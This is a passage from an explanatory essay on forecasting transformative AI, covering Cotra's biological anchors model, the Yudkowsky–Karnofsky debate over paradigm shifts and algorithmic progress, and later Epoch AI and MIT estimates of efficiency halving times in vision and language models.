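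Hernandez and Brown had also found faster rates outside image classification. The compute needed to match a 2014 translation system had fallen 61-fold in three years, a halving every six months. For a stronger translation system, it had fallen ninefold in one year. For Go, it had fallen eightfold in a year, and for the video game Dota it had fallen faster still, but single research groups had produced those gains over short periods. Both translation figures end with the Transformer, so they partly reflect one unusually good design. A forecaster could reasonably have doubted that such gains would continue. A forecaster could also have treated translation as closer than image classification to the systems being forecast, and shortened the halving time instead of lengthening it. Cotra said there was massive room for judgment here and that some readers would prefer a faster rate.

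### The halving time and the cap

Differences in halving time compound quickly. Over ten years, a halving time of 2.5 years reduces the requirement 16-fold, while one of 8 months reduces it about 33,000-fold. That is a difference of about 2,000-fold, nearly as large as the gap between Cotra's median requirements for the short and medium horizons. Cotra chose the slower end of this range. The threefold yearly gain that Astral Codex Ten later took from Epoch AI's data is close to the faster end.

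Cotra also capped how far better algorithms could reduce the requirement, at about a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, a thousandfold for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, ten-thousandfold for the long horizon and a hundred-thousandfold for evolution. She assumed that harder problems leave more room for better algorithms. Gains would start at roughly the chosen rate and slow down as they approached the cap. If the initial rate continued, the medium-horizon requirement would fall by the full thousandfold by about 2040. With an 8-month halving time, it would fall that far in less than seven years.

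The short-horizon anchor shows how the rate and the cap interact. The table gives the approximate year in which someone could afford the training run, based on the anchor's median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP and Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate until they hit the cap. Cotra's own halving time for this anchor was three years.

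| Halving time | Reduction in ten years without a cap | Year with a hundredfold cap | Year without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 1 | 2041 | 2041 |
| 3 years | 10 | 2035 | 2035 |
| 2.5 years | 16 | 2035 | 2035 |
| 16 months | 180 | 2034 | 2032 |
| 8 months | 33,000 | 2034 | 2028 |

With the cap, much faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward by only about a year, because algorithms reach the hundredfold limit before the training run becomes affordable. After that, only cheaper chips and larger budgets can make the run affordable. Without the cap, the same change in the rate brings the date forward by seven years. A critic who changed the halving time but not the cap would therefore see little effect on this anchor and might wrongly conclude that the forecast hardly depends on algorithmic progress.

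Other assumptions can also hide the effect of the halving time, as a test by Astral Codex Ten shows. Astral Codex Ten shortened the halving time to 1.5 years, close to the AlexNet figure, but also reduced the maximum spending from 1% to 0.1% of national output, slowed the fall in chip prices and changed the weights on the anchors. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Several changes that delay the date outweighed the shorter halving time, which advances it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the halving time alone.

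Cotra's probability distribution also leaves out uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who called the model overconfident partly because it uses single values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute. The distribution for the compute requirement spans many orders of magnitude, but every scenario for a given anchor uses the same halving time, so the model does not distinguish a decade with several large advances from a decade with none.

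### Where breakthroughs enter

The halving times and caps cover what Cotra called incremental progress, the steady refinement of network designs and learning algorithms. She distinguished this from a "breakthrough", which would make training a transformative model broadly feasible when it had been impossible or astronomically difficult.

The last row of Cotra's table of anchors covers the case in which AI would need such a breakthrough, where 2020 methods would take even more compute than evolution did. She gave this case a probability of about 10%. She thought 25% would be defensible but did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more. Since she could not use the anchors to estimate how much compute this case would need, she assumed that it would not produce transformative AI this century, and called this assumption somewhat conservative. She therefore counted the chance that a breakthrough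 leads to transformative AI before 2100 as zero, which caps her total probability at 90%, however cheap compute becomes.

A breakthrough could also make a feasible project far cheaper. The weights partly reflect this possibility. The lifetime anchor could hold if researchers could fairly easily design a large model that learns as efficiently as a baby, and the genome anchor could hold if they quickly found a design that works like a genome. These two anchors have a combined weight of 15%. But their weights describe what researchers could do starting from 2020, and they do not rise in later years.

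Suppose instead that the medium-horizon anchor is right about 2020 methods, and that in 2035 somebody discovers how to train a model as efficiently as the lifetime anchor assumes. The median requirement would fall from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 10²⁸ FLOP, a factor of three million. Cotra's forecast cannot represent this discovery, because it caps the fall for the medium horizon at a factor of a thousand. Leaving the discovery out can only make the estimated requirement too high, so in this respect the critics' claim that Cotra erred in one direction applies to the structure of her forecast as well as to the rate she chose.

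The effect on the date is less certain, because the model also leaves out causes of delay. Developers need suitable data and training environments, and the model assumes these will be available once developers can afford the compute. Cotra expected such obstacles to make her probabilities too high for the near future. She expected her probabilities for later decades to be too low, because researchers would have had more time to find cheaper routes. She guessed that the two effects would roughly cancel at the median, which she rounded from 2052 to 2050.

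Holden Karnofsky, who headed Open Philanthropy, accepted that the model essentially leaves out breakthroughs. He wrote in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that a new kind of algorithm, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could bring transformative AI much sooner than the model implies. He saw no particular reason to expect a completely different paradigm within 15 years, but thought 40 years might bring large algorithmic breakthroughs. He put the probability of transformative AI at no less than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. His median was later than Cotra's, partly because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof and lowered his probabilities accordingly.

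## 2021 to 2022: the argument from paradigm shifts

Cotra's forecast includes the steady refinement of existing methods but makes almost no allowance for breakthroughs. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that this makes its central estimate nearly worthless, and probably too high. He made the case in the last part of his dialogue on biology-inspired timelines, where a character named Eliezer argues with one named OpenPhil, whose lines are Yudkowsky's guesses at what Open Philanthropy would say. Holden Karnofsky wrote the foundation's actual reply later that month.

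### Why today's method should overstate the cost

The dialogue is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Yudkowsky pictures its arrival as the point where two lines cross. The hardware available rises over time, and anyone can graph it. The hardware required falls as researchers learn more, and nobody can graph it, because that would take a measure of knowledge and a rule for converting each level of knowledge into a compute requirement. He thinks one can still say something about the direction of the error in a forecast like Cotra's:

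1. The compute needed to build AGI depends on how much its builders know about building it.
2. Knowledge accumulates and rarely goes backwards.
3. Researchers look for the cheapest and earliest route to a goal, and they switch when they find a better one.
4. So a cost calculated for today's method will probably exceed the cost of the method that developers eventually use.

Yudkowsky's main example is an estimate from about 2006 that evolution had used some 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. He recalls dismissing this as a forecast of how much computation AGI would require, even though he did not foresee that the field would turn to gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. He reasoned that only someone with no idea how to design a mind would want to rerun evolution, and that researchers would come to know more than that. He applies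 the same reasoning to Cotra, arguing that thirty years is long enough for an intensively researched field to find a successor to gradient descent on brain-sized networks, even though nobody can name it yet.

He also argues that the computation needed could be far below the biological figures. He estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature allows. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so it has to do in parallel what a chip could do more efficiently in sequence. This supports the claim that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses, but it doesn't show how quickly researchers will find out how to achieve that.

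As the OpenPhil character points out, Cotra could accept all three premises, because they are the reason her model includes a halving time. To count against her, the argument must show that a halving time is the wrong way to represent what researchers will learn.

### A different use of compute

Yudkowsky answers that he expects the builders of AGI to use computing power in a different way, rather than carry out Cotra's computation with better algorithms. Her calculation has a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters learning from about 10¹³ examples. He thinks the first AGI may not even have a number of parameters or a number of examples.

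He gives two historical cases. When Moravec made his 1988 forecast, chess programs searched through moves and needed little or no training, so the compute needed to run a mind seemed to be the right quantity to estimate. Under deep learning, developers spend thousands to billions of times as much computation on training a system as on running it, so the change of method altered which quantity a forecaster needed to estimate.

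The other case is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. A winning entry from 2007 averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. Yudkowsky explains that its makers did not train one large network because wider networks helped little at the time and deeper ones did not work. Researchers had no standard way to turn far more compute into better results. A thousand times as much compute would not have given them a modern language model, so the compute-efficiency gain of later methods over theirs may be undefined.

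He supports the point with an analogy to energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing computation is no better, and only looks better because people know less about how brains compute than about how brains use energy.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky says he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI performance improved systematically with power, systems using as much power as an insect had roughly insect-like abilities, and there were no better measure. He thinks compute comes close to meeting these conditions. This considerably weakens the analogy between power and compute, because researchers have measured how performance rises with compute. But they measured it for current methods. The relation therefore helps estimate how much compute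 those methods would need, but does not settle how much a successor would need.

Jacob Cannell, commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue, thought it unfair to Moravec but agreed with this part of the criticism. He wrote that important algorithmic advances tend to change how performance scales with compute, and that nearly all the important uncertainty is about those changes. A single halving time cannot represent changes in scaling.

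### Two backtests

Yudkowsky argues that a steady rate misdescribes the past by working out what it would imply about older methods. If the compute requirement halved every two to three years, researchers using techniques from before 2017, the year of the Transformer, should have been able to match the language model GPT-2 with only about twice its compute. With 2006 techniques, they should have been able to build a professional-level Go program using 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. More generally, he says, this rate implies that 2006 methods could reproduce any deep-learning result of 2021 with about fifty times the compute.

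The table compares his figures with the exact arithmetic, and adds the faster 16-month rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image classification.

| Result to match | Methods allowed | Yudkowsky's figure | Halving every 3 years | Halving every 2 years | Halving every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Before 2017 | About 2x | 1.6x | 2x | 2.8x |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 2006 | 8–16x | 10x | 32x | 180x |
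| Any deep-learning result of 2021 | 2006 | About 50x | 32x | 180x | 2,400x |

His figures for the longer periods are towards the slow end of Cotra's range, but his objection does not depend on that. If the neural networks of 2006 stopped improving long before they reached professional-level Go, then 180 times AlphaGo's compute would not have been enough either.

Yudkowsky ran neither test and instead relies on the reader to find the implications absurd, which is easier for Go than for GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues later compared Transformers with the older LSTM networks and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so the answer for GPT-2 depends on the amount of compute used.

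The tests are also somewhat unfair to Cotra, because she deliberately chose a slower rate for a transformative model than her sources gave for narrow problems such as Go. She could therefore agree that two to three years is wrong for Go and still use it in her forecast.

She could also reply that her rate covers only incremental progress, and that deep learning was a breakthrough. For Go, deep learning would count as a breakthrough if 2006 methods could not have reached a professional level with any affordable amount of compute. The Transformer would not count as one if older networks could have matched GPT-2 at a tolerable cost. Her halving time would survive this way, but it would exclude the changes that matter most to the dispute.

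Yudkowsky expected an answer of this kind but did not know which one he would get. He inserts the note "Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here" where the OpenPhil character should explain how well its model fits the past. He then objects in advance that anyone who looks back over many possible trends can find one that fits, and that he does not remember people using such a trend to predict the AI of 2020 beforehand. He suspects that defenders of the model decide what it covers partly by looking at what happened. It is fair to ask a forecaster who separates incremental progress from breakthroughs to say in advance which discoveries will count as which. Otherwise, no record of past progress can show that her estimated rate of progress was wrong.

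### The dilemma over the upper bound

The premises imply only that the method developers use will need no more compute than today's method would. The conclusion that Cotra's estimate is too high also requires the premise that today's method would work with roughly the amount of compute she calculated.

The OpenPhil character finds this gap by asking whether the estimate is at least a soft upper bound, meaning that the true requirement probably does not exceed it. Yudkowsky says it is not, because he doubts that the architecture behind the estimate can produce human-level intelligence at all. The character then poses a dilemma. If something like the present method would suffice with about the estimated amount of compute, the estimate is a soft upper bound, and a paradigm shift would make it too high. If the present method might fail with any amount of compute, the estimate is not an upper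 bound, but it is not predictably too high either.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Cotra estimates 10³⁴ FLOP, today's method would work with that much compute, and a new method cuts the requirement a thousandfold. Developers then need 10³¹ FLOP, so her estimate is a thousand times too high. Now suppose today's method would need 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and new methods cut this by a factor of ten thousand. Developers then need 10³⁶ FLOP, a hundred times her estimate. In both cases knowledge advanced and researchers used the method that needed the least compute, but the errors have opposite signs.

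Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in the objection and divides his position into two claims. The first is that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, would provide very little information about when AGI will arrive. The second, which rests on his own model of the world, is that Cotra's dates are too late. After this concession, the claim about dates needs its own support, though many readers would take the four-step argument to establish it.

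Yudkowsky offers what he calls a clever argument for people who insist on reasoning from biology. It uses a range with the computation of all evolution, about 10⁴³ operations, at one end and the computation of a single brain at the other. He suggests that in 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to reach AGI than to rerun evolution. In this argument, gradient descent has since reduced the computation required by about ten orders of magnitude, towards that of a single brain, and further knowledge should keep reducing it. This gives the direction of change, but nobody has tested the figure for evolution or the figure for gradient descent, so the ten orders of magnitude are the difference between two calculations. Yudkowsky advises against using the reduction to predict a date.

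The history of forecasting supports Yudkowsky's argument less well. The OpenPhil character asks why his reasoning would not have led him to tell Moravec in 1988 that AGI would come before 2010. Yudkowsky admits that the criticism has some weight and that as a teenager he had hoped for 2005. Scott Alexander, reviewing the debate on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, thought OpenPhil's objection was strong. Moravec had expected AI too early, and the next paradigm took far more compute than he had planned for. The paradigm after deep learning might also take more compute than expected.

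Deep learning also shows a weakness in the premise about cheap routes. Researchers minimise total cost, which includes their own time and data as well as compute. By Yudkowsky's own account, deep learning uses much more compute than earlier approaches but requires less labour and knowledge from programmers. A future method could likewise use extra compute to avoid collecting data that is expensive or does not exist. Developers would then adopt it because it was cheaper overall, even if today's method could do the job with less compute.

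### Whether GPT-style models would level off

Yudkowsky doubted the upper bound because he mostly suspected that scaling up the exact GPT architecture would not be enough. Even at the size Cotra calculated for a brain, and trained with the gradient descent techniques of the time, he expected its loss to flatten out not far beyond the level of GPT-3. He said it would behave like GPT-4, which did not exist yet and was his name for the next step up, but not much better.

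Models descended from GPT-3 have since far surpassed GPT-4. The guess was wrong if read as a prediction that this line of research would soon stall, but its wording was narrower. Developers changed the architecture, selected better data and added long stages of reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the later models do not show how far the exact methods of 2021 would have gone. Nor has anyone announced a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The later models are therefore good evidence that neural networks kept improving with added methods, but weak evidence about what scale alone would have done.

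The guess also weakens the claim that Cotra's requirement is too high. The more likely it is that 2021 methods would have levelled off, the less reason there is to treat her figure as an upper bound.

### Karnofsky's reply: a bound on the date

Karnofsky disputes the dialogue's description of Cotra's report, but not the premises about knowledge and cheap routes. He says the dialogue gives the impression that she assumed developers would build transformative AI with modern deep learning. But he quotes her as writing that by the time one particular route becomes affordable, somebody may plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. Her probabilities should therefore be underestimates, if the route is possible at all.

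This is almost the same inference as Yudkowsky's, and it includes the condition that the dilemma depends on. Cotra had also quantified that condition by giving a probability of about 10% to the case where 2020 methods need more compute than any of her anchors implies. If she was right, her estimate of the compute required was more likely to be too high than too low. Some of her technical advisers remained fairly confident that her probabilities were low-end estimates. She treated the probabilities as central estimates anyway, because the model also left out causes of delay.

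Karnofsky draws from this that the method puts bounds on the date and does not pinpoint it. He doubts that developers will build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error, as the model supposes. But by 2060, on the model's assumptions, they could afford nearly the largest training runs that anyone could imagine needing, and they would have had forty years to solve other problems. He would be mildly surprised if they had not succeeded by then. For each date he gives a range of probabilities that he could understand someone else holding:

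| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

The reply is correct that Cotra did not ignore other routes, but it is weaker as a defence of the dates that she and Karnofsky gave. If the calculation yields something like an upper bound, the most likely date should be earlier than the calculated one unless other considerations make it later. Karnofsky's median was later than Cotra's because he allowed for a burden of proof. That allowance may be reasonable, but it comes from his judgement about bold claims, not from the model.

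The bound also depends on having a method that works. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from the GPT architecture was a strong contender to produce transformative AI, given enough compute and decades of further innovation, though he did not think the exact architecture would. He called this view "tentative and probably true" in reply to Yudkowsky, who judged that such an architecture would probably fail. Neither had direct evidence, because the claim was about models thousands of times larger than any that existed.

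A commenter called greghb gave a more specific reason why the method might fail. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word, so it could learn from a huge supply of existing text. Tasks that would transform the economy may have no comparable supply of data, and if so, more compute would not help. Karnofsky replied that this was one of the most compelling objections to the model and stronger than the points Yudkowsky had focused on. He still expected that once compute was plentiful, developers would shift their money and attention to data, and that several decades would probably be enough time.

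### How soon a new paradigm might come

Karnofsky rejects outright the claim that if AGI arrives in 2040, it will come by a route nobody knew in 2021. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been among the leading approaches for much of the field's history. AI research may have changed paradigm more often before 2012, but he thinks this was probably because progress was slower. It therefore seems wrong to him to expect confidently that a new paradigm will be dominant by 2040.

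Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a paradigm shift. Yudkowsky says that a much better version of mixture-of-experts, a design that divides a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each input, would fall well within deep learning but would still invalidate Cotra's calculation if it reduced the compute needed by much more than half in two years. Karnofsky's evidence that neural networks will last therefore answers only part of the objection, because neural networks could remain dominant until 2040 while several large improvements to them make a steady halving time badly wrong.

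The remaining disagreement is about how often such improvements come, and neither man offered a rate. Yudkowsky says he knows far less about when the next paradigm will arrive than about whether it will. His premises require only that knowledge grows, so they are compatible with a large discovery every three years or every fifty, and those rates give very different dates.

### What an upper bound says about the rest of the range

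In the discussion that followed, Christiano replied to the other half of the concession, that the biological estimate provides very little information. He argued that even a remote upper bound should change a forecaster's probabilities. Suppose she is sure that 10⁴³ FLOP would be enough for AGI and that 10²³ FLOP is too little, and knows nothing else. She could reasonably start by spreading her probability evenly over the twenty orders of magnitude between them. Each would get 5%, and there would be a 50% chance that 10³³ FLOP is enough. If the upper bound were twenty orders of magnitude higher, each would get only 2.5%.

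Another commenter objected that the computation needed to simulate evolution is irrelevant to the computation needed for a neural network. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster by tuning it. When they make something ten billion times faster, they have usually switched to a different kind of algorithm, and the old one's running time can't be used to estimate the new one's. On this view, the estimate for a neural network should be the same whether rerunning evolution would take 10⁴³ operations or 10⁶⁰.

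Christiano answered that in traditional computer science, the running time of one algorithm is often a useful guide to the running time of a very different one, and that reductions from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁰ operations seem routine. He had much less data for machine learning. Sherry and Thompson's record includes reductions of that order, such as a trillionfold reduction for the maximum subarray problem, but it does not show that such reductions are spread evenly across the range, as his starting guess assumes.

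His argument succeeds against the claim that a bound is uninformative, provided the forecaster believes the bound. A change from 5% to 2.5% for each order of magnitude is large for anyone estimating how likely AGI is in the next few years. But the bound is less secure than it looks, because Cotra's figure for evolution counts only what nervous systems computed, and a developer who reran evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment. If that raised the upper bound from 10⁴³ to 10⁵³ FLOP, the even-chance point would move from 10³³ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

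### Whether compute brings new methods with it

Yudkowsky treated knowledge as a factor that is separate from hardware and that nobody can graph. Carl Shulman, commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue, disputed that the two are separate. He argued that more compute lets researchers run more experiments and makes algorithms that need a lot of compute worth developing. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. He concluded that a forecast should use compute, labour and time, and focus most on compute, the largest source of change. Alexander paraphrased the idea as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear."

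If this is right, paradigm shifts would be much less surprising. New methods would keep arriving as hardware improved, and a growth rate measured over a long enough period would already include their effects. The forecaster would still be uncertain about each decade, but a critic could not say in advance that her rate was too low.

In a comment on the dialogue, Vanessa Kosoy questioned the inference from labour, pointing out that constant labour does not mean constant algorithms, because the amount of labour determines how fast algorithms improve. A team of fixed size that makes one discovery a year will have made twenty after twenty years. Slow growth in the research workforce is therefore no reason to treat its discoveries as minor. Shulman replied that other evidence separates the effects of hardware and software, including comparisons of old and new software on old and new machines. That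 evidence has limits, since the chess experiments favoured hardware at the 1995 level of play and software at the 2015 level.

Kosoy also noticed that the argument supports only part of Cotra's model. If researchers always find a good algorithm soon after the hardware for it exists, biology can serve as an upper bound on the compute needed, because they should match a brain once they have as much compute as biology used. But the three anchors based on brain-sized neural networks, which Cotra gives 65% of the weight, rely on the scaling behaviour of 2020 networks. Those networks might stop gaining from extra compute, and the relationship between size and training compute might be completely different for their successors. Shulman's reply therefore weakens the case that forecasts err in a predictable direction, but it does not show that Cotra chose the right compute requirement.

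### Alexander's assessment

Alexander's review illustrates the dispute with the example of a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist observes that the Moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth of ocean liners, and predicts that spaceships will arrive in the year a ship becomes as large as the Moon. Alexander adjusts the figures so that the answer is 2052, Cotra's median. The scientist measured size, but progress depended on learning how rockets work.

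Alexander also defends Cotra's model. With unlimited compute, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible continuation, so a better Go program only does with less compute what was already possible in principle. By this reasoning a paradigm shift is a large piece of algorithmic progress, and Alexander notes that the model already has a term for that. This answers the claim that efficiency gains cannot represent a new paradigm, because exhaustive search needs a finite amount of compute and the gain over it is therefore a finite ratio. It does not show that the gains are steady, and a comparison with a method that nobody could ever run does not help in choosing a halving time.

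Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's arguments persuasive, that biology is a poor anchor and that unpredictable paradigm shifts are more realistic than gradual progress. He thought they mostly added uncertainty and gave less support to an earlier date. He still gave the report some weight because of Shulman's account of compute and a comparison in which natural and human designs usually differed in efficiency by a few orders of magnitude. But the report barely changed his view because its median was close to what he already believed.

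He could not decide how far to move towards Yudkowsky either, because Yudkowsky had not given a probability distribution. Yudkowsky declined to name years because he thought stated probabilities might be worse than his intuitions, and said only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. Cotra's forecast gives a probability for every year, which later evidence can support or undermine. Yudkowsky indicated only that AGI would probably come sooner, so the main way to compare the two forecasts is to see whether it arrives before or after 2050.

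## 2022 to 2024: measuring progress in vision and language models

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were arguing about a rate that nobody had measured well. Cotra had based her estimate on six image classifiers and Grace's older domains, then lowered it by judgement. From 2022, researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated the rate from many more models, fitting a single formula to all the models in each study. They found halving times of eight or nine months, less than half of what Cotra had assumed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls their study of language models "the canonical paper" on the subject. But the formulas assume a steady rate, so the results are much better evidence of the average rate than of whether progress was steady.

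### One rate for 124 image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, retrained nothing. They collected 124 models with published ImageNet results and estimated each one's training compute, usually from its design, the size of its dataset and the number of passes through the data. They then fitted this formula, apart from a term for random error:

P = σ(c) × σ(d)

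c = a + α_year (Y − 2012) + α_comp log C

d = b + β_year (Y − 2012) + β_data log D

P is the share of images that a model labels correctly with its first guess, and Y is the year. C is training compute and D is the number of training images, both relative to AlexNet's. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants that the fit estimates. The compute and data parts are multiplied together, so a shortage of either limits accuracy.

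A year of progress adds α_year to c, and doubling compute adds α_comp × ln 2. The halving time is therefore ln 2 × α_comp/α_year years, or about eight months with the fitted values of 0.154 for α_comp and 0.159 for α_year. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to random resamples of their data, they got a mean of 8.95 months and a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. The upper end of that interval is just within Cotra's range of two to three years.

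They preferred a formula to the method of Hernandez and Brown, who had tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, because that method's result depends heavily on the chosen target. To show this, they estimated halving times for several levels of accuracy. The last column gives the equivalent yearly gains.

| Target accuracy | Halving time | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9x |
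| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0x |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.7 months | About 250,000x |

The best models of the time scored around 87% without extra training data, so the rate in the last row should not be extrapolated. The direction is the same as in chess, where software looked far more important at the 2015 level of play than at the 1995 level. The fitted formula removes this dependence on performance level by assuming a parallel shift, in which a year of progress in c is worth the same multiple of compute at every level of accuracy.

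### Language models from 2012 to 2023

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to text. They gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers, including 25 models they tested themselves, and could use 231. The tests were two standard collections of text, WikiText (in two versions drawn from Wikipedia) and the Penn Treebank. Researchers had reported results on these for many years, usually as perplexity, e^L, where L is the loss. Ho and colleagues used at most three models from each paper to keep a few papers from dominating the fit.

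They started from Hoffmann's scaling law and let the passage of time shrink both of its error terms:

L = E + (A/N^α) e^(−α_year (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) e^(−β_year (Y − Y₀))

As before, N is the number of parameters, E is the floor, and α and β are the exponents. D is the number of tokens in the training dataset. Ho and colleagues estimate A and B separately for each benchmark. Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The two new constants, α_year and β_year, measure how fast each term shrinks each year when N and D are fixed. In most of the fits, Ho and colleagues set E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

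A year of progress shrinks the first term as much as multiplying N by e^(α_year/α) would, and the second as much as multiplying D by e^(β_year/β). Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up:

halving time = ln 2 / (α_year/α + β_year/β)

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, gives α_year = 0.004, α = 0.068, β_year = 0.036 and β = 0.040. The yearly rates are α_year/α = 0.06 for parameters and β_year/β = 0.90 for data. They add up to 0.96, so the halving time is 0.693/0.96 years, or 8.7 months. The median halving time over resampled data was 8.4 months.

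On these figures, almost all the progress came from using data more efficiently. Erdil and Besiroglu had found that nearly all progress in vision came through the compute term. These results are weak evidence about the kind of improvement, at least for language, because neither α_year nor β_year differs significantly from zero on its own. When one is higher in a resample, the other is lower, so only the combined rate is reasonably well determined.

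With a halving time of 8 months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8, each year. Ho and colleagues extrapolate from 2014, the year of their earliest model with known training compute, to 2023 and estimate a total gain of about 22,000-fold. That total corresponds to a halving time of 7.5 months, and rounding this to 8 months reduces it to about 12,000-fold. Halving times of 4.5 and 14.3 months, the ends of the March interval, would give gains of 17 million-fold and 190-fold.

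The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. The table gives medians with 95% intervals.

| Halving time | March 2024 version | Later conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4–14.8) |
| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 months (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9–24.6) |

In the abstract, the interval went from 5–14 months to 2–22 months. This exaggerates the change, because the first is a 95% interval for the preferred formula and the second is a 90% interval for the pooled formulas. Like-for-like intervals did widen, although the data still ended in 2023. Ho and colleagues had corrected errors in the dataset and now pooled a wider variety of formulas instead of the ten best-scoring fits. Their scepticism about the fast end is reasonable, since a halving time of 0.9 months would mean a 10,000-fold gain every year.

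The way training data is counted affects the estimate about as much as the choice of formula. Some models train on the same text hundreds of times. If D counts every token a model processes, including repeats, the median halving time falls from 6.1 months to 3.0. If the count also assumes a single pass wherever a paper does not report the number of passes, the median is 1.7 months and the interval includes the possibility of no progress. Ho and colleagues distrust a simple count of tokens processed because a model learns less from text each time it is repeated. A version that discounts repeats gives a halving time of 3.4 or 5.8 months.

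### Dividing the gains between compute and algorithms

A simple way to divide the gains between algorithms and compute is to compare how much each has grown. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown about a million-fold since 2014. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, 58% of which comes from compute on a logarithmic scale. They also cite a six-month doubling time for training compute, which implies growth of about 260,000-fold over nine years and lowers compute's share to 56%.

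The other method uses the fitted formula to explain the difference between two models. It starts with the older model's parameter count, amount of data and year, changes them one at a time to the newer model's values, and records how much the predicted perplexity falls at each step. Each factor's share of the drop depends on the order of the changes, so the method averages over all possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values, a term from game theory, where they are used to divide the gains from cooperation.

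In the conference version, algorithms account for 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, 24% from the same recurrent network to GPT-3, and 7% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues summarise the range as 5–40% for algorithms and 60–95% for larger models and datasets. Erdil and Besiroglu had found a larger share for algorithms in image classifiers, 25–70%.

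The formula assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, the falling share in language models mainly reflects the faster growth in model and dataset size that began around 2018, so it is not evidence that researchers were running out of ideas.

To measure the Transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a constant that multiplies the loss of every Transformer in the data. They then calculated how much more compute another design would need to make up the difference. For a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the March version gives 7.2 times as much (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), and the conference version gives 9.6 times (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). The later figure is about 23% of the 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The Transformer's advantage may be larger on long passages of text, and the estimate does not control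 for how much text each model could process at once.

They also treated Hoffmann's scaling law as an innovation, because it showed that developers should train smaller models on more text for the same compute. Epoch AI's summary of the March version equates this with 8 to 16 months of progress, which matches the paper's estimate at the time of a roughly two- to fourfold gain for large models. The conference version puts the gain at 1.25-fold for models the size of GPT-2 and 1.6-fold for PaLM, a much larger model from 2022. At a 7.5-month halving time, that is only two to five months of progress. Such a large revision leaves little confidence in any estimate of how much each advance contributed.

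### What a good fit shows about steadiness

The preferred formula accounts for about 91% of the variation in loss among models left out of the fit (R² of about 0.91). But a formula that assumes exponential growth can fit well even if progress came in a few large steps, so this result does not show that efficiency grew at a constant rate.

If efficiency had changed only in three equal jumps, dividing the nine years into four equal periods, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of efficiency would still explain 94% of its variation. With a single jump halfway through, it would explain 75%. (For m equal flat periods, the share is 1 − 1/m².) A good fit was even easier to achieve with the formula for language models, because it predicts loss, and much of the variation in loss comes from differences in size among models whose training compute spans eight orders of magnitude.

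Fitting a separate level of efficiency for each year would be a better test. Erdil and Besiroglu considered this for image classifiers, but they had too few models, especially from the early years, so the estimates would have been too noisy. They assumed a constant rate instead, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace of innovation was constant.

Ho and colleagues tried a weaker test that let the rate of progress change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. They estimated faster progress after the change whichever year they chose, but the difference was large only for 2017. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but that their data could not reliably detect a smaller one. Researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, so a break in that year would fit the critics' view, though the data before then are sparse and the earlier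 rate is poorly known. Estimating the halving time for other designs alone might have shown whether progress was steady without the Transformer, but the 95% interval was too wide to tell, running from −31 months (a negative halving time means that methods got worse) to 35 months.

The data also could not show whether new methods shifted the scaling curve or changed its slope. Formulas that allowed different or changing exponents predicted the held-out results nearly as well, typically with an R² between 0.88 and 0.91.

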